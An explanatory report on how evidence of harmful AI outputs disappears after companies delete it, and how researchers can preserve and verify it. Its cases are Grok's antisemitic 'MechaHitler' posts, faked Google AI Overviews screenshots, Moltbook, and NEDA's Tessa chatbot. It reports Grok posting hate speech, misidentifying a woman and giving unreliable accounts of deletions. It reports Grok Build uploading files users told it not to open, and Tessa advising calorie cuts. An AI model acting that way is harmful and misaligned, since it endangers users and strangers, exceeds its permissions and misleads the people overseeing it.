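# Preserving trustworthy evidence of deployed AI failures after developers delete it

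## What is lost when a company removes a harmful AI output?

AI systems that the public uses sometimes do harmful things, such as writing an abusive post, giving dangerous medical advice, making a sexual image of a real person or wiping a database. Companies often take such outputs down, or change the system behind them, soon after the first complaints. Anyone who studies the failure later depends on whatever records people happened to save, usually screenshots and news reports. Here, "output" means anything a deployed AI system produces or does, and a "record" is any saved trace of an output, from a screenshot to a line in a company's server log.

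One well-documented removal took place on 8 and 9 July 2025. It concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers in public when users of the social network X tag it in a post. Over the course of a Tuesday the bot praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced what NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) described as "a barrage of offensive stereotypes about Jews". xAI then deleted many of the posts. The events ran as follows, with every hour in US Eastern time:

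- Friday 4 July: Musk announced on X that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".
- Sunday 6 July, 7:01 p.m.: xAI added lines to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's message. One told the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The Verge spotted the change and reported it in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. It could do so because xAI had been publishing these prompts since May on GitHub, a site that keeps a history of edits.
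- Tuesday 8 July, about 2 a.m.: an update to other code began feeding the bot a second, outdated set of instructions. This is xAI's own later account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays.
- Tuesday, about 6 p.m.: after a day of antisemitic replies, the Grok account blamed them on "an earlier model iteration", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.
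- Tuesday, 6:13 p.m.: xAI switched the bot off on X. The exact minute comes from xAI's full statement, of which the Dutch-language page *groks instructies* has an unofficial copy.
- Tuesday, about 7 p.m.: the Grok account announced that it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) carried the text at 9:08 p.m.
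- Wednesday 9 July, 6:44 a.m.: Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) reported the deletion. The same day xAI replaced the underlying model, Grok 3, with Grok 4.
- Late on Friday 11 July: xAI posted an apology and a technical explanation.

The deletions probably began before the announcement. The Australian Computer Society's *xAI's Grok bot goes on anti-Semitic tirade* quotes a reply in which Grok, asked why posts were vanishing, denied deleting one and blamed "the higher-ups at xAI". If that reply dates from the Tuesday, as the order of the article suggests, some posts had disappeared while Grok was still replying. The reply is poor evidence of who deleted them, since nothing suggests that the model had access to the platform's deletion records. The 6 p.m. reply is also poor evidence of the cause, since xAI later said that the fault was independent of the underlying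 language model.

The surviving record consists of screenshots, reporters' quotations from the posts, xAI's explanation, and the public edit history of the system prompt. It preserves the wording of the most shocking posts fairly well, but doesn't show how many posts there were. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator John Hickenlooper's office published, members of Congress told Musk that the bot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They cited no source for the figure, and outsiders can no longer check it by counting the posts. They asked xAI detailed questions about training data and testing, but did not ask it to preserve the posts.

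The cause of a harmful output is harder to recover than its words. At the time, NPR traced the behaviour to the published line about political incorrectness, which xAI withdrew on the Tuesday. xAI later blamed different lines, including one that described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this text appears nowhere in the published prompt history (Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). The public history therefore lacked the instructions that mattered most by xAI's own account. The Verge had warned on the first day that xAI might have made other, unpublished changes.

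xAI's explanation also leaves a gap in time. It covers the sixteen hours from 2 a.m. on Tuesday, yet The Verge had already quoted Grok repeating stereotypes about Jewish film executives before Sunday evening's prompt change. With the full run of posts, each with its time, a researcher could check whether antisemitic replies jumped at 2 a.m. on Tuesday or had been climbing since the weekend. Without them, the explanation rests mostly on xAI's word.

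### Reasons for removal

xAI had good reasons to act fast. In one widely seen thread the bot had linked a named X account to a woman in a video and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, and the account seemed to have no connection with her. Leaving the post up exposed a stranger to harassment. Other users had got the bot to write violent rape narratives. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reports that users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, had complained before xAI announced the removals. There may have been a technical reason too. By xAI's account the faulty instructions made the bot echo whatever stood earlier in a thread, hate speech included, so its old posts could have seeded new ones.

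A platform can hide a harmful post from the public and still keep a sealed copy, together with the thread and the instructions that produced it. xAI evidently had some of this material that week, since it reports testing its fix on simulations of the threads that had triggered the bot's harmful posts. xAI did not say in its statement whether it kept the originals. The European Union later ordered X to retain records about Grok. xAI did publish the text of the faulty instructions, which it did not have to do. Still, deletion benefits a company whatever its motive, because critics can no longer check the company's version of events.

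### How outputs disappear

Even if the company leaves a bot's public reply up, the reply can lose its meaning when the person it answered deletes their post. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of X users who asked Grok to verify claims, sampled queries from January and February 2026 and found that 11.5% of the posts in question had disappeared or become private by August. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) warn in *@GrokSet* that their count of toxic Grok replies is a lower bound because of earlier removals.

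The AI summary at the top of a search page usually has no permanent URL. The search engine generates it in response to a query and may word it differently for the next person. Engineers can remove a harmful answer without deleting anything, by adjusting the system or blocking the query, and they often don't announce the change. If someone checks after such a fix and gets a harmless summary, that is no evidence that earlier summaries were harmless.

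Private chats are normally stored in the user's account and on the company's servers. Some users publish theirs through a share link, a public web address that the chatbot company hosts, but the link stops working if the user or the company revokes it. Even a chat that survives can be hard to interpret. Willison relayed a report from an anonymous subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of the chatbot. Grok had refused to show its system prompt and then agreed that it had instructions not to. Willison first thought this was deliberate, but later added two innocent explanations, a display fault and a stray search result, and concluded that xAI's secrecy made it impossible to be sure. A company's statements about its AI can also disappear. Willison's post preserves, through another person's screenshot, a since-deleted tweet in which an xAI engineer had said that the company does not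 protect its prompts.

Generated images survive deletion better than text because people save the files and upload them elsewhere. But these copies tend not to include the request that produced the image or the name of the account that made the request.

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, may leave nothing for the public to see. Its actions are recorded in logs, which companies commonly overwrite after a set period. In July 2026 the researcher Tinh Dang reported that Grok Build, a coding agent, was uploading users' entire source code, including files they had told it not to open. Its maker changed a server setting later that day to stop the uploads, and Musk promised to delete the data. Users had good reason to want both, but other researchers could no longer observe the behaviour by running the program, and the promised deletion would destroy the fullest record of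 what the company had taken.

If the system still runs after the output is deleted, researchers can try to reproduce the failure. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a similar test from 2025, in which Times reporters supplied Grok with system prompts from different dates through xAI's developer API and put the same 41 political questions to each version. Researchers can use this method to learn how a given set-up tends to answer, but they need to know the prompt, and they can't establish what the bot posted at a particular time.

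It also depends on the model still being available. xAI retired Grok 3, the model in use on 8 July 2025, on 15 May 2026. The old name still works, but requests that use it now go to a newer model, Grok 4.3, according to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. A researcher who missed the notice would test Grok 4.3 and report the results as Grok 3's. Other companies also retire models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 1 December 2026 as the removal date for its older image models.

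### Five properties of a good record

Gruber (2025), on the weblog Daring Fireball, quotes Gizmodo's account of the post about the woman in the video. A user asked "who is this lady?" about a photo, and Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, called her a "radical leftist" and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". Neo-Nazis use "every damn time" to blame Jews for whatever has happened. A researcher might now have a screenshot of this post, cropped to Grok's reply.

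There is fairly good evidence that the screenshot is authentic, meaning that this system produced this output at the stated time. NPR and Gizmodo both quote the phrase about the surname, and xAI apologised for the bot's behaviour that day. The apology doesn't identify individual posts, so it supports this one only indirectly.

Integrity means nobody has changed the record since it was made (archivists call this "fixity"). The matching quotations make it unlikely that someone rewrote the quoted words. They would be weaker evidence if the newsrooms had all worked from one image, and the screenshot itself doesn't show whether they did.

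The cropped image is an incomplete record. A complete one includes the context a reader needs to interpret the output, such as earlier messages, hidden instructions and the model version. The image omits the question, the photo and the thread, which all affect what kind of failure this was. Czopek, citing Rolling Stone, writes that a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called the dead children "future fascists". NPR emphasizes that the bot linked that account to a picture of someone apparently unrelated. The two reports are compatible, but a bot that treats a troll account as genuine needs a different fix from one that misidentifies strangers. The X account is now gone too.

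The screenshot's provenance, meaning its origin and every step it has passed through, may be just as poorly documented. Czopek's article relies on "screenshots of a collection of now-deleted X posts" and does not name the people who took them or give the time of capture.

The remaining task is attribution, which means showing that a particular AI system, and not a person or another system, produced the output. The account name doesn't settle this, because xAI also used the Grok account for official announcements. The notice about removing posts refers to "recent posts made by Grok", and xAI staff presumably wrote it, yet Czopek reports it as something Grok said. The reply about the surname appeared instantly after a question that tagged Grok, which is strong evidence that the bot wrote it. A screenshot cropped to the reply loses that evidence as well.

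### Hashes and digital signatures

Integrity is the easiest of the five properties to secure by technical means. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a common method, "hello" gives a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. If someone had hashed a screenshot of the Steinberg post on 8 July 2025 and lodged the result with a newspaper, anyone could hash the file again today and check whether it had changed. They could not tell from the hash whether the screenshot was genuine, since a forged image can be hashed too.

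A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. A program combines the secret key with the file to make a code, and anyone can use the published key to check that the code belongs to that signer and that exact file. If X signed the word "hello" and someone attached the same signature to "Hello", the check would fail. If a platform signed every post by a bot, together with the time and the post it answered, readers who had saved a signed copy could prove what the platform had published, even after the platform deleted it. They would still need other evidence that the AI, and not an employee, had written the words. An ordinary screenshot carries no signature from the platform, and anyone can fake one by editing the text of the page in a browser before taking it.

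## How do fabricated screenshots weaken the record?

Editing a page in the browser is only one way to fake a post. Farris and Nelson (2024), in *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*, point to online tools such as TweetGen, which turn any name and text into an image of a post, and warn that nobody can tell the result from a screenshot of a real one. People also make false records of AI outputs without touching an image at all. There are at least four methods, and a check that exposes one can miss the others:

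- A fabricated image shows an output that never existed. If the output would have been public, such as a bot's post on X, a researcher can search for the original. A private chat or a search summary has no public original, so the researcher needs the company's logs or other users who got the same answer.
- In a staged conversation the AI did write the words, but only because someone told it to in an instruction that the image leaves out. The Daily Dot reported on an X user who showed how they had directed their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Searching for the original won't expose this, because the post exists. The researcher needs the whole conversation, including any standing instructions.
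- In an impersonation a person writes the words and publishes them under an AI's name. Again the post exists, and the useful evidence is about the account: who controls it, what they sell and when it posts.
- A misleading crop cuts a true output down until it means something else. In 2024 a Google summary told users in bold type to clean a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", which give off chlorine gas when mixed. Smaller type said to use one and then the other, according to The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024). An image of the bold text alone would be authentic and would still overstate the error. The uncropped page exposes it.

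### Real and fake AI Overviews

The bleach answer came from AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search page. Google launched them on 14 May 2024, and within about a week people were posting screenshots of the worst ones. Some very strange answers were real. One recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of nontoxic glue into pizza sauce, apparently based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Another, drawn from the satirical newspaper The Onion, recommended eating at least one rock a day. The journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* that he had confirmed the rock advice himself, and Google later acknowledged both answers.

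Fake screenshots circulated alongside real ones. One image showed Google suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times reported this as a real result, then issued a correction on 24 May saying that it was fake and had never appeared. Neowin's *Google's new AI Overviews in Search are already generating major factual errors* repeated an answer that it is "always safe to leave a dog in a hot car", with the lyrics of a fictional Beatles song as its apparent source. On 30 May Google denied that the dangerous results about dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant or depression had appeared. Quartz reported the denial but, in the same article, listed the Golden Gate answer as something AI Overviews had suggested.

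Newton's explanation is that once Google really was recommending rocks, almost any screenshot looked plausible. The fakes also seem to have come after the real errors. NBC News' *Glue on pizza?* described a shift from authentic mistakes to "a new meme format", which even the musician Lil Nas X used. If that is right, a researcher who gathers viral screenshots late in a scandal will probably collect a larger share of fakes than one who starts on the first day. The share in this case is unclear. Google spoke of "a very large number" of fakes, Newton thought that many of the most viral images were fake, and an Associated Press report in Newsday said that a few fakes had spread widely, but none of them gave a count.

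The evidence that the Golden Gate image was a fake is decent but second-hand. The Times attributed its correction to a Google spokeswoman, and Google published no logs. Google's denial is more credible because it denied specific results while admitting other embarrassing ones, and because one person with a well-documented capture could have exposed a false denial. The spokeswoman had earlier told the Times, much more vaguely, that some examples "were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", which doesn't separate forgeries from answers that may simply have changed.

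Google also encouraged people who saw the disputed screenshots to run the searches themselves. The same post announced more than a dozen technical changes, including new limits on when summaries appear. Times reporters retried six queries that had earlier produced summaries, and only one still did, according to an article whose text is in the AI Incident Database. The queries that no longer produced one included a harmless query about coffee stains on a carpet. By then, a reader who followed Google's advice would often have seen no summary, whether or not the screenshot was genuine.

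### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in late January 2026, was supposed to allow only AI agents to post while humans watched. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing secret languages and the end of humanity had spread widely, and Elon Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity".

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and said the third showed "a post that doesn't exist" (Live Science, *What is Moltbook?*). One of the bots had proposed that agents invent their own language, and its owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs (Reason, 2026). Stewart had no obvious reason to play the story down, since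 he told The Verge that he considers AI scheming a real concern (*Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*).

His findings leave some doubt. A marketer who owns a bot has a motive to stage a post, but his ownership doesn't show whether he typed it, prompted it or merely enjoyed the publicity. The missing post may have existed briefly, and Reason wrote only that it "may have never existed". Moltbook's own pages could not settle these questions, because the site was so insecure that even a live post was weak evidence of what an agent had written. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found he could pose as any agent and rewrite any existing post.

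Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from machine activity by timing. Li collected 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from 22,020 agents. The software behind these agents, OpenClaw, wakes each one at a set interval, on Moltbook every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post. An owner who tells the agent to post immediately breaks the rhythm. For every agent with at least three posts, Li computed the coefficient of variation of the gaps between them:

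$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

Gaps of 3.8, 4 and 4.2 hours give a value of about 0.05. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour and 11 hours have the same mean but give a value above 1. Li read values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to score, 26.5% scored below 0.5 and 36.8% scored above 1. For each of six themes that had made headlines, Li then found the earliest post or comment containing keywords for the theme and looked up the score of the agent that posted it.

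| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post it | Verdict under Li's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular (between 1 and 2) | Likely human-seeded |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion | Very irregular (above 2) | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular (above 2) | Likely human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed (0.881) | Mixed |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts to score | Suggested by the platform |
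| Secret languages | Too few posts to score | Mixed |

Moltbook's instructions to every agent included the phrase "my human", which explains that verdict. None of the six themes began with an agent that clearly posted at regular intervals. Li's main supporting evidence comes from a shutdown after the security breach, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.14% after it.

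The individual verdicts are less certain than the paper's title suggests. The earliest match for "consciousness" was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which may have had little to do with the posts that went viral. The shutdown may also have distorted the scores, because Li's description of the method doesn't mention excluding it from the gaps between posts. If it was included, an agent that posted exactly every four hours, with twelve such gaps and one long silence, would score at least 1.5 and count as human-prompted, whether the silence lasted 44 hours, as Li says, or about 68, as the paper's own timestamps indicate. Including it would also inflate the 87.7%, since any agent that posted before the shutdown and returned straight after it would have the long gap in its history.

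Li acknowledges that there were no posts of known origin to test the method on and that an owner could imitate the rhythm by scheduling prompts. The method was also least informative about secret languages, the subject of Stewart's three screenshots, because it couldn't score the originator and that theme's share of posts barely changed after the restart. Li's evidence of coordination is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, and when they commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which points to one operator running a script.

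It seems likely that people wrote or steered much of what went viral on Moltbook. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review reached a similar conclusion in a separate investigation. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, notes that many posts may reflect what users told their bots to say, even where nobody meant to deceive. A researcher would still need the owner's prompts to tell whether a person steered a given post.

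### The liar's dividend

Fakes also make it easier to dismiss true reports. Once the public knows that fakes are common, a company can call a genuine image fake and hope that people believe it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". AI companies already have reasons to worry about screenshots. Simon Willison has heard that they use the term "screenshot attacks" internally for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot (*Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*).

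*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. Its five survey experiments presented four real political scandals to more than 15,000 American adults, of whom 11,820 read about a scandal and 3,467 watched one on video. The researchers compared false claims of misinformation with apologies, simple denials and no response. The false claims won politicians more support than an apology or silence. They worked mainly against text and mostly failed against video, though one study found an exception. Their effect on whether people believed the scandal was mixed, so some of the gain in support must have come from something other than persuasion, such as loyalty. In a further experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

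It's unclear how far this carries over to AI companies. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is closer to a text report than to footage of a politician, so a false denial might work. But few people are as loyal to a software company as they are to their party. Calling a report fake was also only "at least as effective" as a plain denial, so a company might gain nearly as much by denying the report without mentioning forgery.

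The best-known denial of a true chatbot report involved Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, offered to people seeking help. On 29 May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, wrote on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week. Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice president for communications and marketing, commented "this is a flat out lie", according to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023). Maxwell says that Chase asked for screenshots and deleted her comments after getting them. According to Gizmodo, Chase briefly apologised before deleting them.

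Other people then tried the bot. The psychologist Alexis Conason told Tessa she had an eating disorder and asked how many calories to cut. Tessa suggested 500 to 1,000 a day, the same range it had given Maxwell. Jamie Drago, who works for a treatment company, got 500 to 750. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Separate captures of similar advice from three people make a strong record, which was possible only because Tessa stayed online for another day.

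The denial is therefore well documented, but it was probably a mistake and not a lie, because Chase doesn't seem to have known that Tessa had changed. She had previously told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". That was true of the original version, which could only give prewritten answers, but Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, had since added a feature that generated new ones. Cass's chief executive told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told her organisation about it (Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023)). Chase also seems to have called Maxwell a liar before seeing her screenshots, so she wasn't exploiting doubts about forged images.

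Earlier warnings had left little public trace. In October 2022 NEDA forwarded screenshots in which Tessa had steered Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, towards "healthy" snacks, and the wording soon disappeared. Cass says it also corrected a generated answer in early 2023 but declined to give details, citing the user's privacy. NEDA's chief executive said she didn't know which incident Cass meant. A public log of these complaints would have made Maxwell's account much harder to dismiss.

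### Checking a lone screenshot

People share screenshots of posts for many reasons besides preserving evidence. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) lists six motives: carrying a post to another platform, keeping proof in case the author deletes it, collecting several posts in one image, joking, adding comments or marks, and discussing a post without boosting it. The list is based on examples, so it doesn't show how common each motive is. But it suggests why so many screenshots make poor records. People crop, stitch and draw on them for ordinary reasons, and jokes reach readers who lack the context. During a global computer outage in July 2024, an invented post attributed to Southwest Airlines amused people who knew of the airline's reputation for outdated systems, but others could easily have believed it.

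Farris and Nelson try to recover the details needed to look for the original of a screenshotted post, using the image's layout as a first clue. They distinguish a single post, a reply, a post with another nested inside it, and a "cropped snapshot" of several posts pasted together. Platforms never display a cropped snapshot, so someone must have assembled it. Their script reads the text in an image, picks out authors and dates, and sorts the image by how many posts and authors it contains. It sorted 75 hand-labelled screenshots with an average F1 score of 0.80, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The score does not measure whether the posts are genuine.

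A researcher who has only one image of an AI output can do the following, starting with what will soon become impossible:

1. Put the same question to the system at once and save whatever comes back. A similar answer supports the screenshot, while a harmless one shows little if the company has had time to act.
2. Ask the person who posted the image for the uncropped file, the rest of the conversation and any custom instructions. This is the main way to catch staging and misleading crops. It depends on the person's honesty, since someone who forged one image can forge the messages around it, and many posters merely copied the image from someone else.
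3. Search for the alleged original with a search engine, on fact-checking sites and in web archives. Farris and Nelson report that, in a colleague's tests, the first 50 characters of a post made the most efficient query. A match rules out a fabricated image but not staging or impersonation. A failed search is harder to read. Zaki and colleagues found no trace of a supposed Elon Musk post and reasonably treated it as satire, because so many people watch his account. A bot's reply to an obscure user could vanish within minutes without leaving any trace. One earlier tool checked screenshots automatically against Twitter's own database, with 83% accuracy on a set of 100, but it couldn't judge deleted posts, and Twitter closed the free access that it relied on in 2023.
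4. Look for other people who captured the same behaviour separately, as Conason and Drago did. Reposts of one image count as one witness.
5. If an account published the output, find out who owns it and whether they gain from the attention. A motive is a reason to look harder, and doesn't show who wrote the words.
6. Ask the company whether this exact output appeared, and what records it consulted before answering. An admission is usually good evidence. Particle.news' *Google Patches AI Overviews After Falsely Reporting Year as 2024* describes one from May 2025, when Google confirmed that its summaries had insisted it was not 2025, though it wouldn't explain the cause. A denial is worth much less unless the company shows the logs behind it, and "we couldn't reproduce it" leaves the question open.

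## What do web archives and research datasets capture before deletion?

A saved copy of the original page is the best check on a doubtful screenshot, but somebody has to make the copy before the company removes the page, and usually nobody does. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of a sample of web pages from the previous decade had vanished. According to the Internet Archive, its Wayback Machine, the largest public web archive, holds copies of roughly 15% of those. A bot's reply that stays up for only a few hours is probably less likely to be archived.

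### How a capture works

"Capture" means saving what a web server sent, and "replay" means showing the saved page again in a browser. Suppose a bot has posted a reply on X, and the reply has its own web address. A capture and replay would go like this:

1. A program requests the address. It may be a crawler, which visits pages automatically, or an ordinary browser.
2. The server sends back a status code (200 for success, 404 for a missing page), some technical headers and the page's code.
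3. The code tells the browser what else to fetch, such as pictures and, on many modern sites, the text of the post itself. The browser sends a separate request for each item.
4. The archiving software writes the requests and responses into a WARC file, the standard format for web archives, with the address and time of each.
5. Later, a replay program opens the file. Whenever the page asks for an item, the program supplies the saved response instead of fetching a new one from the live web.

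In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) repeatedly saved 16,627 archived pages to see whether they changed. Their software used a "headless" browser, one without a visible window, to run each page's scripts and load everything the page needed.

A WARC file holds much more than a screenshot, including the original image files, the links and the server's headers, but it holds only what the browser fetched. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use websites, rejected the Wayback Machine as a test environment partly because any step to an unsaved state of a page produces an error. Clicking a button that loads more replies under a post can lead to such a state.

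The date on a capture shows when the archive visited the page, which may be long after the bot posted. The server's headers don't necessarily give the posting time either. In *A Plan For Curating "Obsolete Data or Resources"*, Nelson (2012) requested a tweet that was nearly two months old, and Twitter's "last modified" header gave the time of his request. The posting time has to come from the page or from the post's ID number, which on X encodes when the post was created. *Fact-check?*, the study of people who asked Grok to verify claims, used these ID numbers to find 61 supposed replies that predated the question or carried the wrong time.

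### Crawlers, save buttons and recorders

The Wayback Machine relies mainly on crawlers that visit sites on their own schedule (Zannettou, Blackburn and colleagues, *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media*, 2018). Crawlers can save a page that nobody has yet noticed, but their coverage is patchy. *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of tracking code on health websites, used only two captures a year of each site's front page, because the archive limits the rate of requests and is inconsistent in saving inner pages, which include bots' replies.

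Some web archives save pages on demand, capturing a page as soon as someone submits its address. The Wayback Machine calls this feature Save Page Now. Perma.cc, which Harvard Law School's library runs, makes permanent links for courts and scholars to cite. People often use such services for social media. Zannettou and colleagues sampled about 21 million captures from archive.is, another on-demand service, and Twitter was the second most common source. Copies on Perma.cc are hard for strangers to find because it has no public browsing interface, according to *Examining the Challenges in Archiving Instagram* (2024), so anyone who saves evidence there should publish the link.

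Both methods normally request the page from the archive's own computers, without the researcher's login. A researcher can instead record the page in their own browser with ArchiveWeb.page, an extension from the open-source project Webrecorder that saves what the browser receives as the user clicks and scrolls. The extension can export the recording as a WACZ file, a zip package containing the WARC data, an index, a list of the pages and hashes of the contents. Anyone can open the file in a free viewer, even if the original site and every public archive are offline.

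Recording has two drawbacks. The file may include the researcher's account name, notifications and login tokens, so it's wise to use a separate account. The recording also comes from the researcher, who could have altered it, rather than from a library with no stake in the dispute. Nelson raised the same problem in 2012, asking how anyone could verify an opponent's copy of a damning deleted tweet.

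| Method | Public post with its own address | Long thread | Page behind a login | AI answer generated for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic crawling | Only if the crawler arrives in time | Usually partial | No | No |
| Save Page Now or Perma.cc | Often, but check the result | Usually partial | No | No, the archive would get a new answer or none |
| ArchiveWeb.page | Yes | As far as the researcher scrolls | Yes | Yes, if the recorder is running when the answer appears |

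The investigative group Bellingcat offers a free tool, Auto Archiver, for saving large numbers of posts. It reads web addresses from a list, often a shared spreadsheet, downloads the text, pictures and video it can reach, and records the results beside each address. It can also take screenshots, make WACZ files and submit pages to the Wayback Machine. Because it requests each page again, it can't recover a personalised answer that someone saw earlier.

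### What archives get from X

X, formerly Twitter, is one of the hardest large sites to archive. It used to send complete pages, which crawlers could save easily. In June 2020 it moved to a design in which the browser fetches the content through further requests. Crawlers often failed to make those requests or made them too late, so the saved pages were incomplete (*Exploring the Different Generations of Twitter/X's Tweet UI* (2025)). X kept sending simpler, ready-made pages to Google's crawler until late November 2023, when it began returning a 404 code instead (*The Curious Case of Twitter's Server-Side UI* (2024)).

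*Exploring the Different Generations of the UI for Twitter's Account Pages* (Zaki, 2025) follows the archived account page of Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder. A capture from December 2024 led only to the message "The page is unavailable for archiving", and one from April 2025 replayed incompletely. This is a single account, but archives have saved it unusually often, so less prominent accounts probably fare no better.

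Archived copies can lack what a researcher needs. A post archived in July 2023 was missing its replies, and another, from March 2023, was missing the Community Note (a correction written by other users) that appeared on the live page. Grok usually posts in reply to someone, so a capture of the first post in a thread may not include Grok's reply. Saving the address of Grok's own reply is safer.

Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service for libraries and other institutions, warns that it can capture only what X shows to logged-out visitors, which may not include the latest posts. Captures of search results that load on scrolling may also be incomplete. Sometimes the archive holds a post but can't display it when someone clicks on it in a saved feed, so Archive-It advises users to check whether a post was saved by looking for its address in the crawl report.

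A capture can also look successful when it failed. In 2019 Instagram started redirecting many visitors to its login page, and archives saved that page under the addresses of celebrities' accounts. Aturban and colleagues note that some archives return a 200 code, meaning success, for a saved error page. An entry in an archive's list of captures therefore doesn't prove that the archive has the post, and someone has to open the capture to check.

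### Sites that refuse archives

When an output is gone, news reports about it matter more, but these are also becoming harder to archive. Many publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine, so they disallow the Internet Archive's crawlers in robots.txt, a public file that lists which bots may visit which parts of a site. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, found 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of these crawlers in January 2026 and 382 in May, of which 342 were local outlets. No publisher had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company had taken its articles this way.

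heise's *Fighting AI training* describes the change as a rise of more than 50% in the number of sites that block the archive. The real growth was probably smaller, because between the two counts the reporters added crawlers to their list and checked more sites. They also kept one crawler name that the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, says it doesn't use. A site that disallows only that name may not be keeping the archive out at all. The same doubt hangs over the figure of 23 major news sites in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), which rests on another name that Graham disowns.

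Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. The Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would not always obey these files, but heise finds that it seems to respect recent refusals, such as those by El País and Le Monde. Some publishers have since disallowed every bot they haven't approved. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites had done so by November 2026, including Reuters. The Wall Street Journal exempts more than 60 bots. Such rules also shut out small research archives that the publisher has never heard of, unless they ask for permission. People Inc., another publisher, enforces its refusals with technical barriers against more than 30,000 bots.

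WIRED adds that Reddit also blocks the archive, while The Guardian allows the crawler but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. An empty search result may therefore mean that the page never existed, that no crawler reached it, that the site blocked the crawler, or that the archive has a copy it doesn't show. Other archives are worth trying before drawing a conclusion. MemGator searches many of them at once, and Nelson used it in 2018 to compare disputed screenshots of a blog with archived copies of its pages.

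Aturban and colleagues also saw four of 17 archives change their addresses during the 14-month study without automatic redirects to the new ones. Those four held 1,981 of the sampled pages. The team could not find 20 of these again, and another 517 came back with a different capture time, original address or status code. Of the 182 pages from Perma.cc, 164 had a different capture time and the other 18 were among the 20 never found. The test was strict, since a difference of ten minutes counted, but ten minutes can matter in establishing whether a company acted before or after a complaint. Researchers should keep their own file as well as the archive's link.

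### Deleted posts and the Grok datasets

Large research collections gather posts in bulk before anyone knows which ones will matter, but their public releases may omit the text. The @GrokSet dataset, by Migliarini and colleagues, covers 1,098,394 posts in 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025, a period that includes the "MechaHitler" episode in July. The public release lists each post's ID, whether Grok wrote it, and details such as its time, language and number of likes, but not its text. To get the text, users run a script that requests it from a commercial data service, and the script can't retrieve a post that X has deleted.

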